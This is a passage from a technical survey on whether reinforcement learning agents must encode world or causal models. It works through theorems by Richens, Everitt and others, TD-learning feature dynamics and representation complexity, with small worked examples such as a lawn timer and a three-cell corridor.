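Their alternative is to study one transition at a time. They give the agent a choice between making a transition happen exactly r times and exactly r + 1 times in t tries, and again look for the switching point. If the agent has a failure rate of δ < 0.5 on the goals for that transition alone, then

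| P̂ − P | ≤ 1 / ( 2(t + 1)(1 − 2δ) ) + δP(1 − P) / (1 − 2δ)

The agent can fail at everything else. For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the new bound is about 0.044 for 50 tries, compared with 0.075 from Theorem 1 at the corresponding depth. But the new bound's second term does not shrink with more tries, so at 500 tries the new bound is about 0.033, while Theorem 1's has fallen to 0.024.

The weakness of this approach is how it decides which transitions qualify. Lu and colleagues' procedure uses the agent's choices to calculate a range for a transition's probability, then certifies the transition if the true probability lies within that range. Because this requires knowing the true dynamics, the procedure can show where an agent's implicit model is reliable but can't reveal unknown dynamics. The selection also partly explains the low errors for certified transitions in their experiments. Their agents,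 like those of Richens and colleagues, planned with explicit models.

Lu and colleagues also show that if an agent fails at a set of goals in the real environment, we can construct a false model in which the same behaviour would be competent. Someone who looked only at the agent's choices and assumed it was competent would then recover the wrong dynamics. To rule this out, we have to measure the agent's success in the real environment.

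### A model in the policy

Richens, Everitt and Abel (2025) published their paper at the machine learning conference ICML as *General agents need world models*, a stronger title than that of the other version, which has "contain" instead of "need". On a poster for the conference, Richens, Abel and colleagues conclude that there is "No model-free path to AGI" (artificial general intelligence). The theorem shows that if model-free training produces an agent with the required competence, the agent's policy will encode the dynamics, but it doesn't show that such training must fail.

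Richens and colleagues acknowledge that the agent need not plan with the encoded model, and that the algorithm would work equally well on a table of the agent's first action for every goal. They infer that the activations of a sufficiently capable network must also encode a model, since the policy is a function of the activations. But the algorithm combines the agent's first actions for many goals, and the activations for any one goal might contain little more than the first action for that goal.

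*What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) addresses a question closer to what a network must store. The agent faces several possible environments and is not told which one it is in. Suppose two environments require different actions in the same state for the same goal, and any good policy is likely to pass through that state. The paper proves that if an agent is close enough to optimal in both environments, the distribution of its memory contents in that state must differ between them. Otherwise it would act the same way in both and fail in at least one.

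They tested this in a corridor that ends in a fork, with a goal at the end of either the upper or the lower arm. In half of the episodes, the actions "up" and "down" were swapped. They trained model-free agents with deep Q-learning and used a linear probe to predict from the agents' activations whether the actions were swapped. When an agent first reached the fork, the probe did no better than chance, because nothing in the corridor indicated whether the actions were swapped. When agents with memory returned to the fork after trying an arm, the probe's accuracy rose to between 97% and 100%, but it stayed at 50% for an agent without memory.

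Distinguishing two environments requires much less information than storing their dynamics. In a second theorem, Yamin and colleagues further assume that the memory is sufficient to predict the agent's optimal Q-values for a family of one-step test goals. They show that some decoder can then approximate the local transition probabilities from the memory. The assumption contains most of this conclusion, because the Q-value of a one-step goal is an average weighted by the next-state probabilities.

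The experiment provides some evidence that doesn't depend on this assumption. Yamin and colleagues trained a small nonlinear network to predict the next state at the fork from an agent's activations and its action. For an agent with a recurrent memory that saw only states, the error was 17%, compared with 46% for always guessing the most common next state. For the agent without memory, the network did no better than guessing. So the recurrent agent's activations carried information about the effects of its actions, although it only had to find out whether two of them were swapped.

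## Does robustness to distribution shift require a causal model?

*Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) keeps the goal fixed and changes the environment, unlike the many-goal theorem of Richens and colleagues, which varies the goal in a fixed environment. A distribution shift is a change in the process that generates an agent's observations and outcomes. The paper proves that if an agent makes good decisions under a wide enough range of shifts, its policies determine a causal model of the environment. Such a model can contain information that a transition function lacks.

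### The timer and the meter

Suppose a box with a power light stands beside a lawn. The box is on half the time. The lawn is wet on 90% of the days when the box is on and on 30% of the days when it is off:

| | Lawn wet | Lawn dry |
|---|---|---|
| Box on | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Box off | 0.15 | 0.35 |

The box could be an irrigation timer that waters the lawn, or a moisture meter that tends to switch on when the lawn is wet. Someone who only watched the garden couldn't tell which, because both explanations fit these frequencies.

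A causal model distinguishes the timer from the meter. It is a graph with an arrow from each cause to its direct effects, together with the probabilities of each variable given its direct causes. Let B be the state of the box and W the state of the lawn. For the timer, the arrow runs from B to W, and the probabilities are P(B) and P(W | B). For the meter, the arrow runs from W to B, and the probabilities are P(W) and P(B | W). In both cases, multiplying the two gives the table above.

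The models make different predictions about interventions. The intervention do(B = off) forces the box off, whatever state it would otherwise have been in. If the box is a timer, the chance of a wet lawn falls from 0.6 to 0.3. If it is a meter, the chance stays at 0.6, because turning off a meter doesn't affect whether the lawn is wet.

Richens and Everitt model shifts as *local interventions*, which replace a variable's value v with f(v), where f doesn't depend on any other variable. Forcing the box off is a local intervention, and so is crossing its wires so that "on" and "off" swap. We can define local interventions without knowing the graph, which isn't true of every intervention. For example, we couldn't make the box respond to the lawn if the lawn already responded to the box, because the graph would then contain a loop.

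A *mixture* applies one of several local interventions, each with some probability. Someone might unplug the box on 70% of days and hose down the lawn on the other 30%.

Adding a decision and a utility to a causal model gives a *causal influence diagram*. Here, an agent that can see neither the box nor the lawn has to choose boots or sandals for crossing the grass. Its utility is 1 for boots on a wet lawn or sandals on a dry one, and 0 otherwise. The best choice depends on the shift and on what the box is:

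| Shift | Chance of wet lawn (timer) | Best choice (timer) | Chance of wet lawn (meter) | Best choice (meter) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6 | Boots | 0.6 | Boots |
| Box forced off | 0.3 | Sandals | 0.6 | Boots |
| Box forced on | 0.9 | Boots | 0.6 | Boots |
| Lawn soaked | 1 | Boots | 1 | Boots |
| Lawn dried | 0 | Sandals | 0 | Sandals |

### The three theorems

Theorem 1 assumes that the agent has an optimal policy for every mixture of local interventions on the environment's variables. For almost all environments, these policies determine the causal graph and the probabilities of all variables upstream of the utility. Those variables include causes the agent never observes, as well as ones, such as a weather report, that affect the utility only by informing the agent's decision.

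The theorem also requires that the agent's decision not affect any variable that in turn affects the utility, and that no single policy be optimal for every distribution of the environment's variables. Without the second condition, an agent could be perfectly robust while ignoring its environment, like the regulator that insulated its greenhouse every day.

"Almost all" means the same here as it does for reward functions in the Q-value results, and a designed environment can again easily be an exception. One exception is an environment in which one variable changes the variance of another without changing the expected utility of any decision.

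Theorem 2 allows for imperfect agents. If the agent's expected utility is never more than δ below the best possible, its policies determine every probability in the model to within an error that grows in proportion to δ when δ is small. The recovered graph contains no false arrows, but it may leave out weak ones.

Theorem 3 is the converse. With an exact causal model, we can find an optimal policy after any shift by applying the intervention to the model, calculating each decision's expected utility and choosing the best. For small errors in the model's probabilities, regret grows in proportion to the error.

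Richens and Everitt present their result as a more precise, causal version of the good regulator theorem. Their result is less trivial, since a regulator with a constant policy doesn't meet its conditions.

### Finding where the choice flips

To see how the proof works, suppose we know the utility function and can watch the agent choose shoes, but we don't know what the box does. We want to find p, the chance that the lawn is wet when someone forces the box off.

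The agent's choice after this intervention is sandals, which shows only that p is below 0.5. To find out how far below, we mix the intervention with one whose result we know. With probability q someone forces the box off, and with probability 1 − q someone soaks the lawn. The chance of a wet lawn is then

qp + (1 − q)

When q is 0, the agent should choose boots, and when q is 1, it should choose sandals. It should switch when the chance is exactly 0.5, so

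p = 1 − 1/(2q)

If the box is a timer, the agent switches at q = 5/7, which gives p = 0.3. We can estimate the switching point by trying many random values of q and recording how often the agent chooses boots. The mixing weight plays the same role here as the number of successes in the many-goal theorem.

If someone forces the box on, the agent prefers boots, so we mix this intervention with drying the lawn. The agent now switches at q = 5/9, which implies a 0.9 chance of a wet lawn. The two chances differ, so the box must affect the lawn. With a meter, we would mix the intervention with drying the lawn in both cases, the agent would switch at q = 5/6 each time, and both estimates would be 0.6.

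We can then work upstream to find how often the timer is on. If nobody touches the box, the chance of a wet lawn is 0.3 + 0.6 × P(on). When we mix leaving the box alone with drying the lawn, the agent switches at 5/6, so that chance is 0.6 and P(on) is 0.5.

The general proof works the same way, starting with the direct causes of the utility, then moving to their causes, and so on. At each stage, interventions fix the other variables that might affect the one under study. That variable influences the utility only through links whose probabilities we have already found, so we can solve for its own probabilities. If a variable has many values, a local intervention can keep one value unchanged and map all the others to a single alternative, so only one probability is unknown at a time.

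An imperfect agent can switch in the wrong place. With δ = 0.1, the agent in the timer garden can choose either pair of shoes when q is between about 0.64 and 0.79, so the estimate of p can be anywhere from 0.22 to 0.36. When the box is on, the estimate can be anywhere from 0.82 to 1, so we can still tell that the box matters. If the timer raised the chance of a wet lawn only from 0.3 to 0.35, the two ranges would overlap and we might miss the link.

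### A thousand random environments

Richens and Everitt tested the method on 1,000 randomly generated environments, each with two unobserved binary variables and a choice between two decisions. They randomized the probabilities, the direction of the arrow and the utilities. Their simulated agents chose at random between the two decisions whenever the worse one was within the allowed regret.

When regret was limited to 30% of the difference in expected utility between the two decisions before any shift, the method recovered the correct graph in about 90% of the environments, compared with 50% for guessing. The errors seemed to grow more slowly than the regret.

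These results probably make the method look more tolerant of mistakes than it is. In the garden, the range of q where both choices are allowed is centered on the correct switching point. An agent that picks at random within that range therefore chooses boots about as often as an optimal agent would, and its mistakes largely cancel out. An agent that always chose boots in that range would switch at 0.79, and we would estimate p as 0.36. A trained agent's mistakes could easily favor one choice like this.

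The simulation also computed each agent's choices from the true environment. Like the experiments on the many-goal theorem, it tests whether we can extract a model from a competent agent, but it provides no evidence about what training produces.

### Known shifts, and very many of them

The theorems assume that the agent knows which shift has occurred. Richens and Everitt argue that this assumption makes their result stronger. Knowing the shift can only make the task easier, since the agent could ignore that information. So the harder task, in which the agent doesn't know the shift, must require all the knowledge that the easier one does.

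The argument is valid, but it has little bearing on agents that can't detect a shift. In the garden, an agent that sees nothing and doesn't know the shift must choose the same shoes whether someone has soaked the lawn or dried it. It will fail in one case, so it can't satisfy the theorem's assumption, and the theorem doesn't apply to it. The theorem applies to an agent that infers the shift from observations only if its inferences are good enough to keep its regret low.

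Ceriscioli and Mohan (2026), in *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs*, analyze planning when the shift is unknown. (A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is an environment whose state the agent sees only in part.) The agent keeps a joint belief about the current state and the shift, and updates it after every observation. Sometimes the agent can't identify the shift even from unlimited data. For example, if a fair coin starts landing heads 75% of the time, something might be turning half of the tails into heads, or all of the tails into heads and half of the heads into tails. The agent has a causal model from the start, so the paper shows how an agent could use one, but not that every robust agent needs one.

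The range of shifts is a more serious restriction. Theorem 1 covers every mixture of local interventions on every relevant variable, including those the agent can't see. These mixtures can produce any distribution over the environment's variables. If there are ten binary variables and we know nothing about the graph, isolating each variable in turn means considering all 512 settings of the other nine, or 5,120 cases. Each case needs its own search for a switching point.

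Few agents will face such a range, and a narrower one can reveal much less. Suppose people sometimes hose or cover the lawn but never touch the box. The agent can then choose perfectly without knowing what the box does, as long as it knows that the lawn is otherwise wet 60% of the time. Richens and Everitt expect that agents robust to fewer shifts must still have some causal knowledge, but they don't prove how much.

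The framework also doesn't cover some shifts, such as the introduction of a new variable or a change in which cases the agent sees.

### When decisions change the environment

The condition that the agent's decision doesn't affect the environment holds for a classifier that labels images, but not for ordinary reinforcement learning. Under this condition, the causal model in Theorem 1 contains no effects of the agent's actions on the state, so it is not a world model in the sense of a transition function.

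Richens and Everitt expected that others could remove this condition. Ceriscioli and Mohan prove a version without it in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (2025). "Mediation" means that a decision influences the utility through some part of the environment. Their earlier workshop paper, *Causal Discovery via Adaptive Agents in Multi-Agent and Sequential Decision Tasks*, details an algorithm and its assumptions. The probabilities for the timer come from one of that paper's examples.

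Suppose that taking the boots off their shelf sometimes switches on the timer. The choice of shoes then affects the box, which affects the lawn, which affects the utility. Most of the earlier calculation still works, because the choice of shoes no longer influences the box when someone forces it on or off. The agent still switches at 5/9 and 5/7, so we can still find out how the box affects the lawn.

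However, we can't find out how the shoes affect the box. Let x be the chance that the box is on if the agent chooses boots, and y the chance if it chooses sandals. The expected utilities are:

- boots: 0.3 + 0.6x
- sandals: 0.7 − 0.6y

The difference between them is 0.6(x + y) − 0.4, so the agent's choice depends only on the sum of x and y. The optimal choice is the same whether boots always turn the box on and sandals never do, or the box is on half the time with either. No local intervention on the box or the lawn changes that. Different payoffs would give a different combination of x and y, but still only one equation for two unknowns.

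The algorithm avoids this problem by assuming that we already know which variables the decision directly affects, what else affects those variables, and the probabilities with which they respond. In another of the workshop paper's examples, an AI system controls a sprinkler and earns reward for wet grass, minus a penalty for using water. The algorithm could recover how the month affects the chance of rain, but someone would have to supply the effect of rain and the sprinkler on the grass. This leaves a large gap if we want to know whether the agent has learned the consequences of its actions.

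Ceriscioli and Mohan can fill much of this gap when the agent acts repeatedly. They take two consecutive time steps and treat the earlier action as another environment variable that interventions can change. The later decision has to suit the earlier action's effects, so it reveals them. If the environment's probabilities don't change over time, their algorithm can recover the whole transition function, as well as the causal links between variables within a time step. The algorithm still needs advance knowledge of anything an action affects within its own time step.

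In this construction, the later decision is evaluated only by the reward at that step, so the result applies directly to an agent that is optimal for immediate reward under all the shifts, and not to one that gives up some reward now to earn more later. The workshop paper also requires optimal policies and has no equivalent of Theorem 2 for imperfect ones.

In the fixed environment of the many-goal theorem, perfect choices for one-step goals do not bound any transition probability. One-step choices can be enough when the environment shifts, because we can compare an unknown outcome with a mixture whose probabilities we control.

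### Why many goals are not enough

The two gardens also show what an agent could miss if it learned to pursue many goals in a single environment. Suppose that each day the box and the lawn take their values with the probabilities in the first table, regardless of the previous day and the agent's actions. The transition function is then the same for the timer and the meter. An agent could know every transition probability exactly and make the best possible choice for every goal involving the box and the lawn without knowing which one causes the other.

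The gap appears when someone unplugs the box. The agent knows that the lawn is wet on 30% of the days when the box is off. That figure still applies if the box is a timer, but the right figure is 60% if the box is a meter, and the agent can't determine from the transition function which figure to use.

Tomorrow's lawn can't affect today's box, so we can infer the direction of cause and effect between steps from their order, but we can't do this for variables at the same step. Ceriscioli and Mohan make the direction within a step explicit by writing the transition function as a product with one factor per variable, where each factor can depend on other variables at the same step. The timer and the meter have different factors but the same product. Unplugging the box changes one factor but not the other, so we need to know the factors to predict the result.

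This gap disappears if one of the agent's own actions unplugs the box, because the transition probabilities for that action already include what happens to the lawn. Measuring the environment at shorter intervals can also help, if the lawn then gets wet a step after the timer starts. The extra causal information matters for changes that the agent can't make itself and that affect one of several variables within the same step.

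Robustness to shifts carries over to new goals more easily. By Theorem 3, a causal model is enough to find the best policy for any utility that depends on the variables in the model. Richens and Everitt conclude that the optimal policies for one task under all shifts also determine the optimal policies for other tasks in the same environment. For example, we could use the agent's choice of shoes in the timer garden to work out how to bet on whether the box is on.

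Theorem 1, however, covers only what is upstream of the original utility. In the meter garden, the box is downstream of the lawn and has no effect on the utility. The agent can choose the right shoes under every shift without knowing anything about how the meter responds, so we couldn't learn from its choices how to bet on the box.

### Does the theorem assume its conclusion?

It may not be surprising that we can extract a causal model from an agent that acts well after every possible intervention, since such an agent seems to know the effects of those interventions already. Richens and Everitt reply that each decision reveals very little, because the agent never states a probability and its choices depend only on differences in expected utility. Yet these decisions are enough to determine how variables that the agent never observes affect one another.

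This is a good defence of the mathematics. But the theorem's conclusion depends mostly on requiring low regret under so many shifts, and an agent can be useful without meeting that requirement. Richens and Everitt note that deep learning can exploit many regularities other than causal structure, and that these may be enough for good decisions in many real tasks.

One could also object that the agent might merely store a list of what to do after each shift. Richens and Everitt claim only that the policy is "informationally equivalent" to a causal model, which means that the model can be identified from the policy. In this case, the list and the model can be very similar. There are infinitely many mixing weights, so the agent can't store a separate answer for each. It could store the switching points 5/7 and 5/9 instead, but those are the probabilities 0.3 and 0.9 in another form. With many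 variables, an agent might store its switching points in a form much harder to recognise as a model.

### Relearning after each shift

The hardest case to interpret is an agent that adapts by learning again. Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor deciding whether to prescribe pain relief to patients with two diseases that nobody can observe directly. After a treatment cures one of the diseases, the doctor tries both options and sees which works better. We could work out how the diseases affect each other by watching how the doctor's policy changes after each intervention.

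The doctor doesn't need to know any of this. In the garden, a simple learner could keep two running averages, one for how well boots have worked since the last shift and one for sandals. It would eventually choose the right shoes after every shift, and we could use its choices to work out that the box waters the lawn. But the learner stores only those two numbers and resets them at each shift, so the causal information comes from the new data it collects afterwards.

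The theorems still apply to this learner, because they concern the policy an agent has after each shift, however it got there. Richens and Everitt discuss the case of transfer learning, where a system trains in some environments and then has to perform in others. They argue that if a learning method reliably finds good policies, its training data from all of these environments together must identify the causal model. An agent that relearns can therefore acquire causal knowledge from this data, but it may never hold the whole model at once.

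Their claim that the agent itself must have learned a causal model applies to adaptation without retraining. They give the example of another doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have received a certain treatment. This doctor knows about the treatment but can't experiment on the patients, so any knowledge of how it affects their diseases and symptoms must come from before the move.

Training data also limit what such an agent can know. An agent that has only watched an undisturbed garden can't know, without some further assumption, whether to choose sandals when someone unplugs the box. Training an agent to perform well across many environments rewards causal knowledge, but Richens and Everitt acknowledge that it may not produce it.

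Many agents fall between these two doctors and need a little new data after a shift. The amount they need might indicate how much they had already learned. Suppose the timer starts running on 90% of days instead of 50%. A learner that stores P(B) and P(W | B) has to update only P(B). One that stores P(W) and P(B | W) has to update all of its probabilities. The chance of a wet lawn rises to 0.84, and the chance that the box is on rises from 0.75 to about 0.96 when the lawn is wet and from 0.125 to about 0.56 when it is dry.

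Earlier researchers had proposed using the speed of adaptation to discover which causal model is correct. In *An Analysis of the Adaptation Speed of Causal Models*, Le Priol, Babanezhad Harikandeh and colleagues (2020) find that the causal model adapts faster by a large factor when the intervention is on the cause. Fast relearning after such a shift would therefore be some evidence that an agent already had part of the causal structure, but weak evidence on its own, because the shoe-chooser with two running averages can also recover quickly when it has only two options to try.

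## Does value learning by itself push predictive features into hidden layers?

The theorems so far concern an agent's outputs. The information a probe can decode from the hidden layers depends on training, and several researchers have analysed how value learning affects those layers without an added prediction loss.

### How features change during training

These analyses split a value network into two parts. The layers up to and including the last hidden layer turn a state into a short list of numbers, called its *features*. The output layer multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. If Φ is a table with one row of features per state and w is the list of weights, the values of all the states are V = Φw.

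Q-learning is a temporal-difference (TD) learning method. TD methods train the network on targets that include its own estimate for the next state, which is called *bootstrapping*. In Monte Carlo learning, the targets are instead the returns that the agent actually collects.

Lyle and Rowland (2021), in *On The Effect of Auxiliary Tasks on Representation Dynamics*, treat TD learning as a continuous process. Let r be the list of expected rewards in each state and P_π the matrix of transition probabilities averaged over the policy's actions. The error in each state is

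δ = r + γP_πΦw − Φw

and the features and weights change at the rates

dΦ/dt = α δwᵀ
dw/dt = β Φᵀδ

where α and β set the learning speeds. The dynamics enter through P_πΦw, the expected estimate at the next state, which pulls the features of a state towards those of the states that tend to follow it. Monte Carlo targets have no such term, so the values move in a straight line from their starting point to the true ones. With TD learning, Lyle and Rowland point out, the estimates pick up transition structure on the way even if the environment contains no reward at all.

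They find no such guarantee for the features of a network with a single output. If rewards are rare, the network can predict values near zero by shrinking w. The features Φ then stop changing, because w multiplies their update.

### A corridor with three cells

Suppose an agent in a corridor of three cells moves left, stays put or moves right with equal probability, and stays where it is if it walks into a wall. P_π is then:

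| From | To cell 1 | To cell 2 | To cell 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cell 1 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Cell 2 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Cell 3 | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |

An *eigenvector* of this matrix is a feature whose expected value at the next step is a fixed multiple of its present value. The multiple is its eigenvalue. The corridor has three eigenvectors, written here as their values in cells 1, 2 and 3:

- (1, 1, 1), with eigenvalue 1
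- (1, 0, −1), with eigenvalue 2/3
- (1, −2, 1), with eigenvalue 0

The leading eigenvector has the same value in every cell, so it is useless for telling cells apart. Every transition matrix has this eigenvector because the probabilities in each row sum to 1. The second eigenvector measures position along the corridor. Its value in cell 1 is 1, and its expected value after one step is 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 0 = 2/3, which is the current value multiplied by the eigenvalue, 2/3.

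Lyle and Rowland prove that features align with the leading eigenvectors if a very large number of outputs predict the same values from shared features, each output has random weights that never change, and there is no reward. The random weights average out, which leaves

dΦ/dt = −(I − γP_π)Φ

Each eigenvector's share of a feature then shrinks at the rate 1 − γλ, where λ is its eigenvalue. With γ = 0.9, the rates in the corridor are 0.1, 0.4 and 1, so the shares of the leading eigenvectors last longest. A feature that starts as a detector for cell 1, with values (1, 0, 0), becomes roughly (0.27, 0.20, 0.14) by time 5. It now reflects how close each cell is to cell 1, information the network could only have learned from transitions.

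This is still far from a world model. In cell 2, moving left leads to a position of 1, staying to 0 and moving right to −1, but the matrix contains only their average. If we swapped the effects of "left" and "right", P_π and its eigenvectors would stay the same, much as the Q-values did when we swapped the exits in the four-state environment. The features don't even determine the averaged dynamics, since an agent that stayed put half the time would have the same three eigenvectors, with eigenvalues of 1, 0.75 and 0.25.

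### One reward or many

Adding a reward to this model makes its features less informative about the transitions, because every feature ends up as a multiple of the value function. The eigenvectors describe only how the features change on the way there. *Towards a Better Understanding of Representation Dynamics under TD-learning* (Tang and Munos, 2023) gives the simplest case, a network with one feature equal to V and a weight of 1. Its value predictions are perfect, but it has captured nothing general about the transitions. If each step that starts in cell 1 earns 1, that feature is (4.75, 3, 2.25). The recovery method of Letcher and colleagues might still extract dynamics from this network's outputs for many states, but a probe reads the features of only one state at a time.

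Many different rewards give a better result. When Lyle and Rowland replace the single reward with a large number of random ones, the features settle on random mixtures of the corresponding value functions and no longer collapse onto a single direction. Tang and Munos obtain a related result without freezing the weights. They assume instead that the weights adjust fully before each change in the features. If P_π is symmetric and the rewards are varied enough to treat every state alike, the quantity

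Tr( Φᵀ(I − γP_π)⁻¹Φ )

never falls during training. For features of fixed length at right angles to each other, it is largest when they span the leading eigenvectors.

Real environments rarely have symmetric transition matrices, so Tang and Munos also simulated 100 random matrices with 30 states. They gave the network two features and between one and eight random rewards. The measure rose further and faster with more rewards, and eight seemed to be enough for good features. On 15 Atari games, predicting the values of random rewards improved only marginally on a well-tuned agent.

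The assumption about the weights matters a lot. Lyle and Rowland let the weights learn too, in a Four Rooms grid with 10 features and 20 outputs. One feature they tracked first came to resemble a smooth eigenvector, as in the theory, but later converged to the most jagged one, whose eigenvalue is the most negative.

### Features that predict themselves

A stronger link to prediction comes from Le Lan, Tu and colleagues (2023), in *Bootstrapped Representations in Reinforcement Learning*. They give the network one reward per state, so that it learns the successor representation, and ask where the features can stop changing. If training covers all states equally, the features can settle only where

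P_πΦ = ΦF

for some small matrix F. In other words, the expected features at the next step must be a linear function of the present ones.

In the corridor, the features (1, 1, 1) and (1, 0, −1) meet this condition, but a constant feature paired with a detector for cell 1 does not. The detector's expected next value is 1/3 in cell 2 and 0 in cell 3, but the two cells have identical features, so no function of the features can equal both values.

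Le Lan and colleagues also prove that certain self-predicting sets of features are unstable if they leave out leading eigenvectors, so training will tend to move away from those sets. The proof assumes that P_π has a full set of real eigenvectors, that the weights have converged at every point in training, and that each state's features can change independently of every other state's, which is not true of a neural network. They describe the result as a step towards a proof of convergence. In simulations with 30 random 50-state matrices, training found the predicted features.

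Very simple dynamics can break the pattern. If three states follow each other in a fixed cycle, no pair of features that includes the constant feature can predict its own next values, and the features of a two-feature network keep rotating without settling. Le Lan and colleagues prove that the features are equally good for learning values at every point of the rotation. But a probe trained on them at one moment might fail soon afterwards.

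Features that predict themselves matter because of an older equivalence, which Parr and colleagues published in 2008. Suppose the features are fixed, and D is a diagonal matrix that records how often the policy visits each state. We could fit a linear model of the environment by least squares, with one part that predicts the next features and another that predicts the reward:

F = (ΦᵀDΦ)⁻¹ΦᵀDP_πΦ
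q = (ΦᵀDΦ)⁻¹ΦᵀDr

The values in this model have weights that satisfy w = q + γFw. Multiplying both sides by ΦᵀDΦ and rearranging gives

ΦᵀD(I − γP_π)Φw = ΦᵀDr

which is also the equation for the weights that linear TD learning converges to. A model-free learner and a model-based one therefore arrive at the same values, and if the features predict themselves, the model of how they change is exact.

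For example, with the position feature alone and a reward of (1, 0, −1), q is 1 and F is 2/3, so w = 1 + 0.9 × 2/3 × w, which gives w = 2.5. TD learning reaches this value from experience without calculating F.

The equivalence doesn't mean that the network stores F. With one feature, we can calculate F from w, q and γ, but with ten features we have only ten equations for the 100 numbers in F, so many models of the features fit the same weights, as value equivalence would suggest. Learning values for ten independent rewards would give us enough equations to determine F.

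### Averaging over actions

All of these results concern P_π, whereas a world model has to distinguish the effects of different actions. Learning the values of several policies doesn't automatically help. In Lyle and Rowland's model, the features then behave as if the agent followed the average of those policies, unless the weights for different policies start out in separate subspaces.

The architecture of the network may matter more. Le Lan and colleagues note that their analysis can be extended to Q-values, where features can belong to state-action pairs. The corridor has nine such pairs, and their transition matrix has an eigenvector with the same eigenvalue as position, 2/3. This eigenvector is 1.5 for every pair that leads to cell 1, 0 for those that lead to cell 2 and −1.5 for those that lead to cell 3. Multiplying it by 2/3 gives the position of the next cell, so a linear probe could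 read the outcome of each action directly from this feature.

The proof doesn't cover this matrix, which has too few independent eigenvectors, so the example shows what such a feature would contain but not that training would find it. The example also has no direct counterpart in networks that take only the state as input and have a separate output for each action. Their hidden layers don't receive the action, so the output weights must encode some of what distinguishes one action from another.

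### Bootstrapping can also destroy features

The alignment theorem covers the directions of the features but not their size. In the corridor without rewards, if the constant and position components of a feature start equal, the position component is about 0.25% as large as the constant one by time 20. The features still span the right directions, but in practice they are all nearly constant and therefore useless.

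In *Implicit Under-Parameterization Inhibits Data-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2020) found a similar loss in trained networks. They measured the *effective rank* of the features in the last hidden layer, which is the number of directions needed to account for 99% of the sum of the singular values (the sizes of the features along each direction). When they trained deep Q-networks on fixed sets of Atari data, only 20 to 100 of 512 directions remained active. Using four times as much data did not prevent this. When the agents collected their own data, more training steps per step of experience lowered the rank further, and performance usually fell with it.

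Several controls suggest that bootstrapping is the cause. The rank still fell when Kumar and colleagues restarted the network from scratch before each round of fitting, and when they trained it only to evaluate a fixed policy. The rank did not collapse when they trained the network on Monte Carlo returns. In a gridworld, they also fit a linear function of the features to the optimal Q-values, and the error grew as the rank fell.

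The bootstrapping that brings transition structure into the features can also remove most of those features. In one simplified model, each round of bootstrapping multiplies the reward by another power of P_π combined with a smoothing effect of gradient descent. High powers of a matrix magnify the gap between its large and small singular values.

These experiments describe earlier agents rather than current ones, and the collapse isn't inevitable even in theory. Tang and Munos prove that if the weights always adjust before the features do, the features keep their lengths and the angles between them. But when Tang and Munos tried to approximate this in Atari agents by making the output layers learn faster, performance usually got worse.

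### A network with real gradient steps

Most of the theory so far treats features as entries in a table. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Feature Evolution of Temporal Difference Learning*, instead follow the gradient steps of a finite network with one hidden layer. They construct a family of random environments in which an observation x has d components and the next observation depends on hidden quadratic functions of x, which the network has to discover. The expected TD target for action a then always has the form

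c_a + xᵀC_a x

whatever value estimate the agent currently uses for the next step.

Under certain conditions, a single TD update provably makes the hidden features more correlated with the quadratic part of the target. Updating the whole network also moves its predictions 2(d + 1) times as far in this direction as updating the output layer alone, or 22 times as far if d is 10. A rough value estimate for a later stage of the task is also enough to produce useful features for an earlier stage that has no reward.

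This result is the clearest evidence that ordinary value learning shapes hidden layers around the dynamics, but it concerns only a small part of the dynamics. When d = 10, there can be up to 54 hidden quadratic functions, but the target for each action involves only one weighted sum of them, the one that predicts the current value estimate. Other sums may become relevant as the estimate changes, but the update does not reward learning sums that never affect a value. The result also requires the quadratic part of the target to be large enough to stand out from sampling noise, and the environments were designed to make the proof possible.

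### Would simulating the environment save space?

Another argument for hidden world models is based on the limited size of networks. If the dynamics are simple but the optimal Q-values are complicated, the most compact way to produce the Q-values might be to represent the dynamics and calculate from them.

Dong, Luo and Ma (2019) construct such an environment in *On the Expressivity of Neural Networks for Deep Reinforcement Learning*. The state is a number between 0 and 1, best read as a string of binary digits. Action 0 deletes the first digit and shifts the rest forward. Action 1 does the same and also flips the digit in position H of the new state (ignoring carries), where H = 1/(1 − γ). The agent receives a reward of 1 whenever the first digit is 1, minus a small penalty for taking action 1.

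For each action, the graph of the next state against the current one consists of at most three straight lines. If digit H + 1, which is about to move into position H, is 0, the best policy flips it so that it will earn a reward when it reaches the front. As the state increases from 0 to 1, that digit alternates so often that the policy has 2^(H+1) pieces, which is 2,048 for γ = 0.9 and about 2.5 × 10³⁰ for γ = 0.99. The optimal Q-function is a fractal. Dong and colleagues prove that no network with a fixed number of layers and a width polynomial in H can come close to the best return.

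A deeper network might manage by shifting the digits once per layer until the relevant one reaches the front, which would amount to running part of the environment's rule. But training isn't guaranteed to find this solution, and the network could end up with a poor approximation. Dong and colleagues report that model-free algorithms of the time, including deep Q-learning, failed to reach the best return in such environments even with enough data. They treated the complexity of Q-values as a reason to plan with an explicit model rather than to expect an implicit one.

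*On Representation Complexity of Model-based and Model-free Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Huang and Russell, 2023) makes the comparison with logic circuits instead of straight lines. In its introductory example, the state is a string of n bits, each action flips two chosen bits, and the agent earns a reward when all the bits are 0. A small circuit of fixed depth can compute the transitions. Because every action preserves whether the number of 1s is odd or even, the agent can reach the reward from 0110 but never from 0111. Anything that computes the optimal values must therefore determine whether that number is even, and no fixed-depth circuit of polynomial size can do this. Zhu and colleagues extend the result to a much broader class of environments. They also found that, in simulated robotics tasks, networks approximated the transitions and rewards more accurately than they approximated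 the optimal Q-function.

Values that are hard to compute don't always require simulation, however. A deeper circuit can determine whether the number of 1s is even by combining the bits one at a time, without representing what any action does. An agent that learns only a policy has an easier task, since it can act optimally by flipping any two 1s until none are left.

Compactness can also favour leaving the dynamics out. Dong and colleagues point out that the Q-function can be much simpler than the dynamics when complicated parts of the state, such as the scenery in the earlier video-game example, never affect the reward.

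## What do auxiliary predictive losses add?

Value learning encourages hidden layers to represent the dynamics, but only partially and unreliably. Many designers of model-free agents encourage this more directly by also training the network to predict what happens next, although the agent never uses those predictions to plan.

### An extra head on the network

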